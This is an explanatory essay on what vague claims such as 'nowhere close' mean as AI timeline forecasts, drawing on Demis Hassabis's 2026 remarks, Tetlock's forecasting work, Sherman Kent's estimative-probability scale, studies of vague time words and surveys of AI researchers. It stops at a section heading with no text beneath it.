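# How to interpret "nowhere close" as a claim about AI timelines

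## What "nowhere close" leaves out

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability. The level people argue about most is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across cognitive work, though some definitions demand more than others. Some people give their timeline as a year or a probability. Many others say only that such AI is "nowhere close", "nowhere near" or "far off". Listeners tend to hear this as a forecast, but to use it as one they have to fill in several details the speaker left out.

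Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, spoke more than once at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reported that he had described current systems as "nowhere near" human-level AGI. Further down, the same article reported that he gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade and a timeline of "five to 10 years". Someone who read only the opening paragraphs, which place him next to Yann LeCun, who rejects large language models as a route to human-level AI altogether, would take Hassabis for a sceptic and miss that he thinks AGI could well arrive in the early 2030s.

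### What Hassabis said, and in what order

The remarks come from two separate conversations. The earlier one was a panel with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, moderated by Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*. In the World Economic Forum's transcript of that panel, Hassabis never says that AI is "nowhere near" AGI, and he doesn't state the 50% himself. Minton Beddoes reminded him of his forecast from a year earlier, a 50% chance that AI would match the full range of human mental abilities by the end of the decade, and asked whether he stood by it. He answered, "I think I'm still on the same kind of timeline." Later he mentioned his timelines "of like five to 10 years away" and added that this "isn't a lot of time".

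"Nowhere near" comes from a podcast, also recorded at Davos, whose transcript was published as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026). Kantrowitz had asked about a suggestion by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the field has already passed AGI. Hassabis flatly disagreed and defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, "and I mean all". Such a system could produce a new theory of physics, as Einstein did with general relativity, or found a new genre of art, as Picasso did. Today's systems, he said, "are nowhere near that". He added that robotics was also "way off" human physical skill, and ended his answer by putting AGI, with all of these abilities included, five to ten years away.

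The dismissal and the date came a few sentences apart in the same answer. "That" also referred to invention at Einstein's level, and Kahn paraphrased it as "AGI". The paraphrase is fair under Hassabis's definition, because a system without that kind of inventiveness would not count as AGI, but it misleads a reader who uses a less demanding definition. Benjamin Larsen, an AI safety lead at the World Economic Forum, introduced the panel on the Forum's podcast with the working definition from its council on AGI, which describes AGI as a system that can do tasks that require human-like cognition in a range of digital settings. He said some systems can already do that to some extent. Because these definitions differ, Larsen and Hassabis could agree on every fact about current models and still give opposite answers about how close AGI is.

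Hassabis has since moved his date forward. He gave his next estimate in a talk at Stanford in May 2026, and McDowell (2026) published an automated transcript in June, in which the year 2030 appears as "20, 30". His most recent estimate appears in an October profile in the *Wall Street Journal* magazine, which Mint republished as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. By then he had become chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and chair of DeepMind.

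| When and where | What Hassabis said | Years this points to |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026, Forum panel | "same kind of timeline" as 50% by the end of the decade | even odds by about 2030 |
| January 2026, panel and podcast | five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 |
| May 2026, Stanford | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026, magazine profile | two to three years | 2028 to 2029 |

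The two January answers are slightly inconsistent. If AGI is at least five years away in January 2026, it will arrive in 2031 or later, so the chance of having it by the end of 2030 should be small. Hassabis was presumably speaking loosely both times. Kahn's phrase "within the decade" is also ambiguous, since it could mean by the end of 2030 or within ten years.

Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) calls the trajectory of his estimates disputed, because the profile gives his earlier 2026 figure as three to five years and other outlets give longer ones. Dating each figure by month resolves most of the dispute. In January he said five to ten years, and in May he estimated 2029 to 2031, which was about three to five years away. From January to October, the far end of his range moved about seven years earlier. His definition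 did not change over that time, and the October profile still describes AGI as the full cognitive range of the human brain.

### The missing parts

The first thing "nowhere close" leaves out is a description of the target capability that is clear enough for people to recognise its arrival. The term "AGI" alone is not clear enough, as the difference between Larsen and Hassabis shows.

The listener also isn't told the forecast horizon, the period a prediction covers, such as "by the end of 2030". Two people who give the same probability for the same capability can still want different policies if one is thinking of 2028 and the other of 2036. On the Davos panel, Amodei thought that AI better than humans at everything might be one to two years away, perhaps a little longer. He told Hassabis that he wished the slower timeline were true, and he argued for withholding advanced chips from China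 to allow more time to handle the technology.

A forecast horizon is different from the "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR's figure is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, so "task horizon" is a safer name for it. For example, a model with a ten-hour task horizon at a 50% success rate completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person ten hours. Turning a series of these figures into a date requires assumptions about how fast they will grow and what task length would be enough.

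"Nowhere close" also leaves out how likely the speaker thinks arrival is. It might mean that arrival before the horizon is impossible, that it is unlikely, or merely that the speaker would bet against it. An arrival distribution states the belief most fully. It gives a person's probabilities, year by year, for when the target capability arrives, including the chance that it never does. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2032 and 85% by the end of 2050, with a 5% chance that it never happens. Her median date, the date by which she gives the capability a 50% chance of having arrived, is the end of 2032. A second forecaster could share that median but give a 30% chance of arrival by the end of 2028. Both would name the same date if asked when they expect the capability, but they would answer quite differently if asked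 whether to be ready for it by the end of 2028.

People can reasonably say "nowhere close" with different parts of the probability distribution in mind. One speaker might mean that her median estimate for advanced AI is decades away. Another might mean only that it won't arrive this year or next, and have no firm opinion about the 2030s.

Finally, a forecast depends on conditions. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AGI probably needs one or two more big breakthroughs, and named continual learning (a model that goes on learning after its training ends) and better memory among the candidates. He left open the possibility that scaling up existing methods might be enough. On the panel he said that AI systems improving AI systems without a human in the loop could speed up progress, and that he would welcome a slower pace if companies and countries could coordinate one. Two forecasts of "five to ten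 years" mean different things if one assumes uninterrupted progress and the other allows for an agreed slowdown.

### Why nobody can mark it right or wrong

Suppose AGI, by Hassabis's own definition, arrives in 2029. A critic could say that he badly misjudged things when he used the words "nowhere near" in January 2026. A defender could answer that he was describing the systems of that month, which really were nowhere near AGI, and that he never promised the gap would last. Those words alone could not settle the dispute, but he also gave years, which can be checked.

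Settling the claim would take resolution criteria, written rules for what evidence, from what source and by what date, would make a forecast true or false. Hassabis's proposed "Einstein Test", as described by Free Press Journal, could supply part of them. The test is to train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can independently derive general relativity, which Einstein did in 1915. This defines one part of the target far more precisely than the word "creativity" does. The test would still need a rule for what counts as independent, a deadline and someone to judge the result. With those in place, "nowhere near" could become, for instance, "less than a 5% chance that any system passes by the end of 2028", a probability that a sceptic could dispute as too high or too low.

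Optimists can be just as vague. Minton Beddoes asked Amodei whether he stood by his forecast of a model at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields by 2026 or 2027. He replied that he didn't think it would be "that far off". On its own, this is no easier to check than "nowhere near", because almost any arrival date can count as not that far off. But he added that he could see it taking a few years and found it very hard to see it taking longer, which gives later readers something to check.

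In *Superforecasting* (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner write that "Obviously, a forecast without a time frame is absurd," in a passage quoted by Econlib. Yet forecasters make such forecasts all the time, they say, because speaker and audience share a rough, unspoken idea of the period, so nobody notices at the time that it is missing. Years later, the words remain but people have forgotten what period they assumed.

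The best-known prediction with this problem is probably Steve Ballmer's about the iPhone. According to Life Club's summary of Tetlock and Gardner's book, media outlets reported it in April 2007, when Ballmer was chief executive of Microsoft. The Innovation Nexus (2025) traces his words to an interview with *USA Today*, in which he said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would get "any significant market share". The prediction now appears in lists of terrible predictions. Tetlock and Gardner discuss it in their chapter on keeping score, and Shortform summarises their objection as being that the wording is too vague to judge. It doesn't specify how much market share would be "significant". The Investor's Podcast adds in its summary that Ballmer never said which market he meant, though it also counts the iPhone's revenue against him, which is not a measure of market share.

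Ballmer's "no chance" gives an extreme probability, while people who say "nowhere close" usually give none. Like them, though, he named no year. His listeners in 2007 may have assumed he meant the next few years, in which case the fair test is the iPhone's early sales. People who quote him now test him against everything that has happened since. Most of them are probably right that he misread the product, but they can't show that his sentence was false without choosing a market, a threshold and a date for him.

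### Why speakers leave the parts out

One explanation is self-protection. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, says that high-status pundits have learned a "survival skill": they appear to take risks without taking them. They describe a vivid scenario but give no conditions, time frame or likelihood, so no one can assess their accuracy. He grants that this is partly rational, since the world is full of surprises and pundits want to keep their credibility with people who share their beliefs. He contrasts it with forecasting tournaments, where entrants must give explicit probabilities for well-defined outcomes within well-defined periods. Tetlock and Gardner, in *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It*, say that a famous pundit has little reason to enter one. Everyone expects the pundit to beat ordinary entrants, so the pundit would gain nothing by winning, and their research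 suggests a good chance of losing.

The other explanation, also from Tetlock and Gardner, is more charitable. They say that people who omit time frames are usually not being dishonest. People rely on shared assumptions in conversation, so nobody expects someone who says over lunch that robot plumbers are nowhere close to add a probability and a deadline.

Hassabis's case fits the charitable account better, since he volunteered a definition and a range of years in the same answer, but people later quoted the phrase without them. This must happen often, because "nowhere near" makes a better headline than a definition and a range. It is worth checking the full answer before accusing anyone of hedging.

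He may still have motives, and motives can also lead people to give near dates. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he acknowledged some of his urgent language was meant to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. At Stanford he complained that some of his peers are far too certain, and suggested that fundraising may motivate some of their messaging.

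A listener rarely needs to decide which explanation is right, since it is simpler to ask, "By when, and how sure are you?" Speakers who were only being brief will usually have an answer. A speaker who won't answer may be evading the question or may never have had a date in mind, but either way, the listener learns not to plan around the remark.

A health ministry deciding how many radiologists to train might ask two advisers about AI that could do a radiologist's whole job without supervision. Both might answer "nowhere close," though one, who has spent her career in software, means about three years and the other means about fifty. The ministry would record that they agree and leave its training places unchanged. A student entering medical school that autumn would need more than a decade to qualify as a specialist. By then the AI would have been available for years if the first adviser is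 right, but on the second adviser's estimate the student could finish a full career before it arrives.

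## How differently people read vague words about time

The two advisers to the health ministry are hypothetical, but a similar misunderstanding occurred in 1951, when a group of US intelligence officers agreed on a sentence about probability without noticing that they meant different things by it. Later research on words such as "recently" and "soon" points to a similar problem with time.

### "A serious possibility"

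Sherman Kent served on the Board of National Estimates, which oversaw the US intelligence agencies' joint forecasts. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the agencies produced an estimate in March 1951 titled "Probability of an Invasion of Yugoslavia in 1951". Its key judgment was that preparations in the Soviet satellite states made an attack "a serious possibility".

A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow Board members what odds they had meant when they agreed to the wording. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20, with the others spread between them.

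The estimate named an event and had a deadline in its title, so only the likelihood was vague. About twenty specialists had worked on the draft. Someone who hears "nowhere close" on a podcast is worse off, because the speaker usually gives neither the event nor the deadline, and the listener had no part in choosing the words.

The episode is weaker evidence about language than its fame suggests. Kent was writing from memory almost fourteen years later, about a small group. His question also mixed up what the phrase meant with how likely the members thought an invasion was. A Board member who answered 80 to 20 may have thought "serious possibility" meant those odds, or he may have expected an invasion and accepted the phrase as near enough. In the second case, the spread of answers would partly reflect a disagreement about Yugoslavia that the wording had hidden. Either way, the chairman could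 not have worked out the odds from the phrase.

In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reports a survey for the CIA that covered terms such as "highly probable", "unlikely" and "we believe". He found general agreement about "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms. So a word can sometimes be clear without a number, but a listener has to know which words people agree on.

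Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They first listed eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but dropped the list because its distinctions were finer than intelligence data could support. They then started from the numbers and settled on five levels: "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). They kept "possible" for things whose odds nobody could estimate, and they banned adjectives in front of it, which would have ruled out "serious possibility".

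Kent's scale doesn't include "nowhere close". If a speaker says that AGI is nowhere close and is plainly talking about 2030, one listener might hear "almost certainly not", which on Kent's scale means a 2% to 12% chance of it happening, and another might hear "probably not", which means 20% to 40%. A government could reasonably ignore the lower range for some purposes, but it would be foolish to ignore the higher one. Kent also worried about readers who hear a negative and stop listening, and he reminded them that "unlikely" meant about one chance in four that the thing would happen.

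Some of Kent's colleagues resisted the scheme. He called them "poets", and one told him he was using artificial definitions to give language a bogus precision. Kent rejected most of this but granted, with regret, that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and that they will miss a careful writer's exact meaning. He gave up on an agreed vocabulary and on printing the chart in every estimate. A definition helps only readers who have seen it, so anyone who proposed a standard meaning for "nowhere close" would have the same problem. It is easier to put "less than 5% by the end of 2030" in the sentence.

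### Words that stretch to fit the event

The same time word can also cover different lengths of time depending on what it describes. In *Implicit Quantification of Temporal Adverbials*, Van Jaarsveld and Schreuder (1985) give the examples of John having just smoked a cigarette and John having just married. The cigarette was presumably minutes ago, while the wedding could have been last month. They ran two experiments in Dutch on how context narrows the meaning of such words, among which they include "soon" and "recent". The results suggested that people's willingness to use one of these words for an event depends on how long they think such events last and how often they think they happen.

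*An Empirical Study on Vague Deictic Temporal Adverbials* (Kenneweg, Balcerak Jackson and colleagues, 2024) reports five online surveys, each with 100 adult native English speakers. Each survey covered one kind of event in the life of an imaginary man named Tom: brushing his teeth, a birthday, a vacation, a year abroad or a marriage. Participants read, for example, that Tom's birthday was one day ago, then rated how well the statement "Tom had his birthday recently" applied. They used a five-point scale from "doesn't apply" to "completely applies", which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Each survey tested "just", "recently", "some time ago" and "long time ago", each at seven distances in time.

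Ratings for "just" and "recently" were highest immediately after the event and then fell, with "just" falling faster. "Long time ago" had a vague starting point and applied to everything further back. Changing the event mostly stretched or squeezed the rating curves without altering their shape. Ratings changed fastest for brushing teeth and slowest for marriage.

In *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (2025), Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues turned this into a model with one part for the event and one for the word. They added a sixth event, a sabbatical, which brought the data to 16,800 ratings.

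The event part takes the time $t$ since the event and converts it into a score:

$$P_{Ev}(t) = \Phi(t/\sigma_e)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the score starts at 0.5 when the event happens and rises towards 1 as time passes. $\sigma_e$ sets how slowly it rises. The researchers estimated it separately for each event and got about 16 hours for brushing teeth and about four and a half years for marriage.

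The word part takes that score, $x$, and returns how well the word applies:

$$P_{Adv}(x) = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{x-\mu_a}{\sigma_a}\right)^2\right)$$

Each word has its own peak $\mu_a$ and width $\sigma_a$, which are the same for every event. "Recently" has a peak of 0.45 and a width of 0.09, and "long time ago" has a peak of 1.00 and a width of 0.23.

Suppose the event happened a month ago. For a birthday, the event score is about 0.56, and "recently" applies to a degree of about 0.5. For a marriage, the score is 0.51, barely changed from its starting point, and "recently" applies to a degree of about 0.8. For brushing teeth, the score is practically 1, so "recently" doesn't apply at all. The table shows roughly when each phrase reaches the middle of the scale, where it "partially applies", based on the fitted values.

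| Event | "Recently" has faded to half | "Long time ago" has risen to half |
|---|---|---|
| Brushing teeth | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| Birthday | 1 month | 4 months |
| Vacation | 5 to 6 weeks | 5 to 6 months |
| Sabbatical | 2 to 3 months | 11 months |
| Year abroad | 4 months | 17 months |
| Marriage | 7 to 8 months | 2 years 8 months |

According to the model, "a long time ago" describes brushing your teeth ten hours ago about as well as it describes a wedding more than two and a half years ago. Someone who heard the phrase without knowing the event would have almost no idea how long ago it happened.

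People still disagree somewhat about these words when they know which event is being described. The model's predictions differed from individual ratings by 0.20 on average, a little less than one step on the five-point scale. A rival model with a separate curve for every pairing of word and event did no better, which suggests that much of the error comes from participants disagreeing with one another. The average error was largest for "some time ago", at 0.28, and smallest for "just", at 0.16. The survey design may also have affected the ratings, because the researchers chose the range of times for each event from their own experience, and participants may have taken those ranges as a hint about what counts as long. For "long time ago", the range was an hour to three days for brushing teeth and a month to eight years for marriage.

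All six events are familiar and in the past, so applying the results to "AGI is far off" is an inference, but the model suggests why people might interpret that phrase differently. People know roughly how often birthdays come and how long a vacation lasts. AGI would arrive for the first time only once, so it has no usual interval, and each listener has to borrow a scale from something else. An engineer used to a new model every few months could sincerely call three years far off, while a historian thinking of the spread of electricity could call thirty years close. They might understand "far" and "close" in the same way and differ only in what they compare AGI with.

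If "nowhere close" resembles "long time ago", it also has a vague minimum and no maximum. A speaker who uses it would then be ruling out the near future, without saying how long that lasts, and taking no position on whether the capability arrives in fifteen years or two hundred. This would explain why the unspoken time frames Tetlock and Gardner describe so often fail when a remark reaches a new audience, which assumes its own time scale.

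Listeners may also disagree about when the near future ends. *When Does the Present End and the Future Begin?* (2021) reports that people differ over when the present becomes the future, and that their answers are consistent over time. Those who thought the present ended sooner were more likely to make choices with the future in mind. These studies concerned people's own decisions, and it is still unknown whether the same differences affect how people interpret "not any time soon".

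### A later date that feels closer

Jing Hu and Sam Maglio of the University of Toronto published experiments in 2018 that cast doubt on the assumption made so far, that "close" stands for some amount of time even if people disagree about how much. Neuroscience News' *When Three Months From Now Feel Right Around the Corner* describes the experiments.

Hu and Maglio asked people about future events whose timing was unknown, such as using a gift certificate. They led some participants to think abstractly, roughly about why one does something, and others to think concretely, about how. Participants estimated the timing in units such as days or weeks, and also said how far away the event felt. The abstract thinkers gave later dates than the concrete thinkers, yet felt the event was nearer.

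The researchers think people judge how far off an event feels by comparing their estimate with the span of time they have in mind, which is longer for abstract thinkers. In an invented example, one person expects to use the certificate in 90 days and is thinking about the coming year, so the wait takes up a quarter of that span. Another expects to use it in 45 days and is thinking about the next two months, so the wait takes up three-quarters. The event feels further off to the second person, even though they expect to use the certificate sooner.

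If forecasts about AI work in the same way, ranking people by whether they call AGI close could put them in the wrong order. A philosopher who thinks in centuries might expect AGI in 2045 and call it close. A product manager whose plans run to the end of next year might expect it in 2032 and call it nowhere close. A newspaper would present the philosopher as the believer and the product manager as the sceptic, although the product manager expects AGI thirteen years earlier.

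This result should be treated with caution because Hu and Maglio drew on construal level theory, whose basic claim found little support in a large test. The theory holds that people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time, in space, socially or in likelihood. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, with 11,775 usable participants from 27 countries and regions. For distance in time, they repeated a well-known 1998 experiment. The original effect was large, at 0.92 standard deviations, while theirs was 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval that only just excluded zero. The effects of distance in space and likelihood were even smaller and could not be distinguished from zero. Social distance had the opposite effect to the one predicted, but that effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for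 how pleasant the answer options sounded.

Calderon and colleagues tested whether distance makes people think abstractly. Hu and Maglio had tested nearly the reverse, whether thinking abstractly changes people's estimates of time, so their finding could still be true even if the larger theory is wrong. But the theory was part of the reason to expect that finding, and without it the evidence is mainly a few experiments about personal errands. It is easier to believe that whether a wait feels long depends on what people compare it with, and this simpler idea is enough to produce the reversal in the newspaper example.

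Other research also separates how distant an event feels from its date. *1995 Feels So Close Yet So Far*, an article in *Psychological Science*, reports three studies on why one past event can feel more distant than another from about the same time. An event felt further away when people could recall more later events related to it, while unrelated events made no difference. The studies covered only past events. If the effect also holds for future ones, a researcher who can name a dozen unsolved problems between current systems and AGI might feel that AGI is a long way off, while an outsider who can name none might feel that it is near, even if both expect it in 2035. Asking either of them whether AGI is "very far" or only "quite far" would give a more exact report of the feeling without revealing the date they expect.

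### How "long" came to mean ten or twenty years

The AI debate's own vague time words, "short timelines" and "long timelines", have changed in meaning within a few years. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote about the change in "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short", an April 2025 essay in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*.

Toner recalls that before ChatGPT (released in late 2022), people with short timelines argued that extremely advanced AI had a real chance of arriving within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years. They wanted to start preparing at once because preparation might take decades. People with long timelines answered that there was no evidence of anything so advanced coming in, say, the next 30 years, and that work on present-day harms such as bias and surveillance should come first. Toner mentions an 8,500-word post from 2016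 arguing that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of being developed by 2036, which was a bold claim at the time.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord summarises her account as saying that many firm supporters of long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which used to count as short. His example of a short timeline is Amodei's statement in February 2025 that AI amounting to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly come no later than 2030. His example of a long one is a median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI. Amodei and Erdil are forecasting different things, so the gap between their dates shows only roughly how much they disagree.

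This looks like the comparison effect again, with people calling a timeline long if it is longer than most other people's at the time. Ord reproduces a graph showing that the average forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a prediction website, fell from about 50 years away to about five years away within a five-year period. Someone who said "twenty years" throughout would have had a short timeline compared with that average at the start and a long one by the end. Readers therefore need to know when "she has long timelines" was said to interpret it. The same is probably true of "nowhere close", though Toner's evidence concerns only the words "short" and "long".

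Helen Toner's account also depends on whose forecasts one looks at. The opening of her essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, and a reader replied that long timelines had become short only among people she knows about "in tech circles". The reader wrote that two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon take their jobs. The physicists laughed and answered, "not in our lifetimes".

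The reader suggested that the physicists might not have kept up with the latest AI, or that people in technology might not know enough physics to see how much a physicist's job involves. One roomful of people is weak evidence for either explanation, and the question was about a particular job rather than human-level AI. People may also have laughed for reasons unrelated to forecasting. Still, the anecdote shows that the new usage had not reached everyone, and Toner's essay doesn't establish how far it had spread.

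Suppose one of the physicists had quietly disagreed with her colleagues and expected AI to be able to do her job by 2045. They would have thought this alarmingly soon, while AI forecasters would have said she had long timelines.

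## Finding out what is being denied

The physicists who laughed at the idea of losing their jobs to AI named a period, their own lifetimes. Someone who says only that AI is "nowhere close" may not be making a claim about time. A listener has to find out what kind of claim it is, and then which capability it concerns, before asking for dates and probabilities.

### Four claims that sound alike

People use "nowhere close" to make at least four different claims. They may mean that today's systems fall far short of the target capability, or that the capability won't arrive for many years. Some mean that the way companies now build AI will never produce it, however much money and computing power they spend. Others mean that the subject doesn't deserve attention now.

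One question is usually enough to identify each claim.

| What the speaker may mean | What to ask | An answer that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Today's systems fall far short | "What would a system have to do that the best ones can't do now?" | A list of missing abilities |
| Arrival is many years away | "By what year would you give it an even chance?" | A distant year |
| The present method will never get there | "Would you say the same about AI built in a completely different way?" | "No, that might work" |
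| The subject doesn't deserve attention now | "Would you still want to drop the subject if it were five years away?" | "Yes" |

A speaker who answers yes to the last question has reasons that don't depend on the date, while one who says "of course not" was making a claim about dates.

None of the four views implies any of the others, though they probably sound like one view because many people hold all four at once. Hassabis thought in January 2026 that current systems were nowhere near AGI and also that AGI might be five years away, so a large gap today doesn't imply a long wait. Someone can also think the gap is small and still expect a long wait. An engineer might believe that driverless taxis already handle 99 trips in 100 as well as a human driver would, but that it will take another 25 years before they can handle the rest, which involve things like flooded roads and police officers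 waving cars onto the pavement.

A claim about whether present methods will work doesn't establish when AI will reach the target. Someone can think that present methods will work but that the chip factories and power stations they need will take 30 years to build, while someone else thinks that present methods are hopeless and expects a better one within two years. Present methods might also have brought today's systems close to the target even if they can never reach it.

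People's priorities depend on more than how far away they think something is. A head teacher might expect AI tutors as good as her staff within three years and still refuse to discuss them this month because the school roof is leaking. People can also expect a long wait and want work to start now. In December 2024, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave an even chance by 2042 of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. That was 18 years away, yet 72% of respondents wanted more or much more research on AI safety, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. These totals don't show which respondents held both views, but a majority that large almost certainly includes many who expected a long wait.

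People can take a risk seriously without it being their main concern. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Asked an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or future. In the AI Impacts survey, about half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The two studies used different samples and methods, but their findings are compatible, because a researcher can give an extreme outcome a 10% chance and still worry more about fake videos.

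### LeCun's "never"

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is clearly making a claim about method. Kahn reports that at Davos in January 2026, LeCun said we are "never going to get to human-level intelligence by training LLMs" (the large language models behind today's chatbots) or by training on text only. He argued that LLMs have done so well because language is easy. They can pass the bar exam and write code, but there are still no domestic robots and no cars that drive themselves everywhere. He thinks LLMs lack a world model, which would let a system predict the consequences of its actions and so plan. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which hopes to develop world models from video.

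LeCun's "never" applies to a way of training AI, so it leaves open when a system with a good world model might reach human level. He called his approach "the next AI revolution", which suggests that he doesn't expect to wait for generations, but "next" is as vague as "soon". A forecaster who puts LeCun down for 2060 based on these remarks alone has made the year up. To get a forecast from him, someone would have to ask how likely he thinks world models are to work, and by what year they would give human-level AI if they did.

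Claims about method are also hard to check because methods change gradually. Suppose a company trains one model on text and video together, adds a world model that predicts the results of actions, and reaches human level in 2031. LeCun could say that the world model made the difference, while his opponents could say that the system was an LLM with additions, and both would have a point. It helps to ask in advance which change would mean the system no longer counts as the method the speaker is dismissing.

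LeCun's examples also show that he has physical abilities in mind. Someone who cares only about office work could accept everything he said about robots and cars and still expect LLMs to take over most desk jobs. That person and LeCun would disagree about much less than their overall claims about timelines suggest.

### Three-quarters of the experts

A well-known survey result is easy to mistake for a timeline in the same way. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a set of forum notes, highlights that 76% of respondents thought scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. The survey accompanied a report on the future of AI research by the presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 24 experienced researchers worked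 on the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and the survey covered 475 people.

The result is about whether scaling will lead to AGI, so it doesn't show that three-quarters of experts think AGI is far off. A respondent could have answered "very unlikely" while expecting a new approach to succeed by 2030, or while expecting AGI in 2090 or never. The 76% is the share of people who chose one of two vague terms, not the probability that scaling will fail. People who agree on such a term may have quite different odds in mind, as Kent found among his colleagues.

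The result is also broader than The Decoder's headline. "Current approaches" covers more than language models, so a respondent who doubted them would be doubting much more than LeCun does. The word "current" also ties the answer to early 2025, a date people leave out when they repeat it. If companies have changed their methods since then, the 76% doesn't measure what those researchers think of the new ones. Van der Weij notes that 67% of respondents were academics and only 19% worked for companies, where much of the scaling happens.

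A smaller poll by the news site Cybernews asked about method and timing separately. It was conducted online in early October 2026 with 103 people who had all published or contributed to papers on AI. According to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Yet 66% thought AGI already existed (22.3%) or expected it within two years (24.3%) or in three to five years (19.4%).

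Of the 103 respondents, 54 said that a breakthrough was necessary and 68 chose "already here" or one of the near dates, so at least 19 must have done both. Some of them may have contradicted themselves by saying that AGI already exists and that it still needs a breakthrough, and the published percentages don't rule out that all 19 did. A more natural explanation is that many expected the breakthrough to come soon. The poll was small, and a news site's online sample may not represent the field, but the overlap is a reason not to infer a date from the AAAI result.

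Journalists can mistake a claim about methods for a claim about timelines. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French account of the same poll, has a subheading about whether superintelligence is "still out of reach". The paragraph below it reports that 69.6% thought superintelligence would need a breakthrough, but gives no dates. The poll did include time estimates, and Playtech reports that 20.6% expected superintelligence in six to ten years and 12.7% thought it might take more than 25.

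### Choosing the target

Once the kind of claim is clear, the next step is to identify which capability the speaker means. "Human-level AI" doesn't specify which tasks count, which humans set the standard, how reliable and cheap the system must be, whether a demonstration is enough, or whether physical work is included. Researchers have answered these questions differently, sometimes while using the same term.

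| Source of the definition | Which work | Compared with whom | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys, "high-level machine intelligence" | every task | human workers | must be cheaper |
| A 2019 survey, "human-level machine intelligence" | more than 90% of economically relevant tasks | the median person paid to do the task in 2019 | no condition |
| Cybernews poll, "AGI" | a wide range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones | a well-trained human | no condition |

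The 2019 definition comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Both it and the AI Impacts definition are abbreviated HLMI, but a system could easily meet one and not the other. Machines that beat the median worker at 95% of tasks, but cost twice as much as people and couldn't do the remaining 5% at all, would count as HLMI in the 2019 survey. They would fail the AI Impacts definition on both tasks and cost. A speaker could then truthfully say that HLMI had arrived, using the 2019 definition, or that it was nowhere close, using the AI Impacts one.

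Whom the AI is compared with can matter as much as the list of tasks. A legal AI that drafts contracts better than the median solicitor may still be worse than the partner who checks them, and a client with a billion pounds at stake will care how it compares with the partner. Hassabis sets a higher standard by comparing AI with scientists such as Einstein.

Reliability is easy to overlook because "better than a human" sounds like a complete standard. A system could be right about drug doses more often than a nurse and still, once in a thousand cases, make a mistake no nurse would make. Whether it is better than the nurse depends on whether one counts errors or harm. METR avoids part of this problem by giving a success rate with every task horizon. Someone who says AI can't do a job can likewise say how often it would have to succeed.

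Someone who says "nowhere close" may also be talking about when people will use AI, rather than when someone could build it. The AI Impacts survey tells respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption". It counts a single task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could implement it in less than a year if it chose to, even if nobody has yet built a system that does it. A hospital manager who says that AI is nowhere close to doing a surgeon's job may be thinking of the years of trials, training and insurance disputes before hospitals routinely use a working machine. She and a survey respondent could give dates decades apart without disagreeing about the technology.

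The two questions can differ just as much over physical work. "Every task" includes wiring a house and performing surgery, whereas Cybernews asked only about intellectual tasks, so one group's date doesn't answer the other's question.

### Every task or every job

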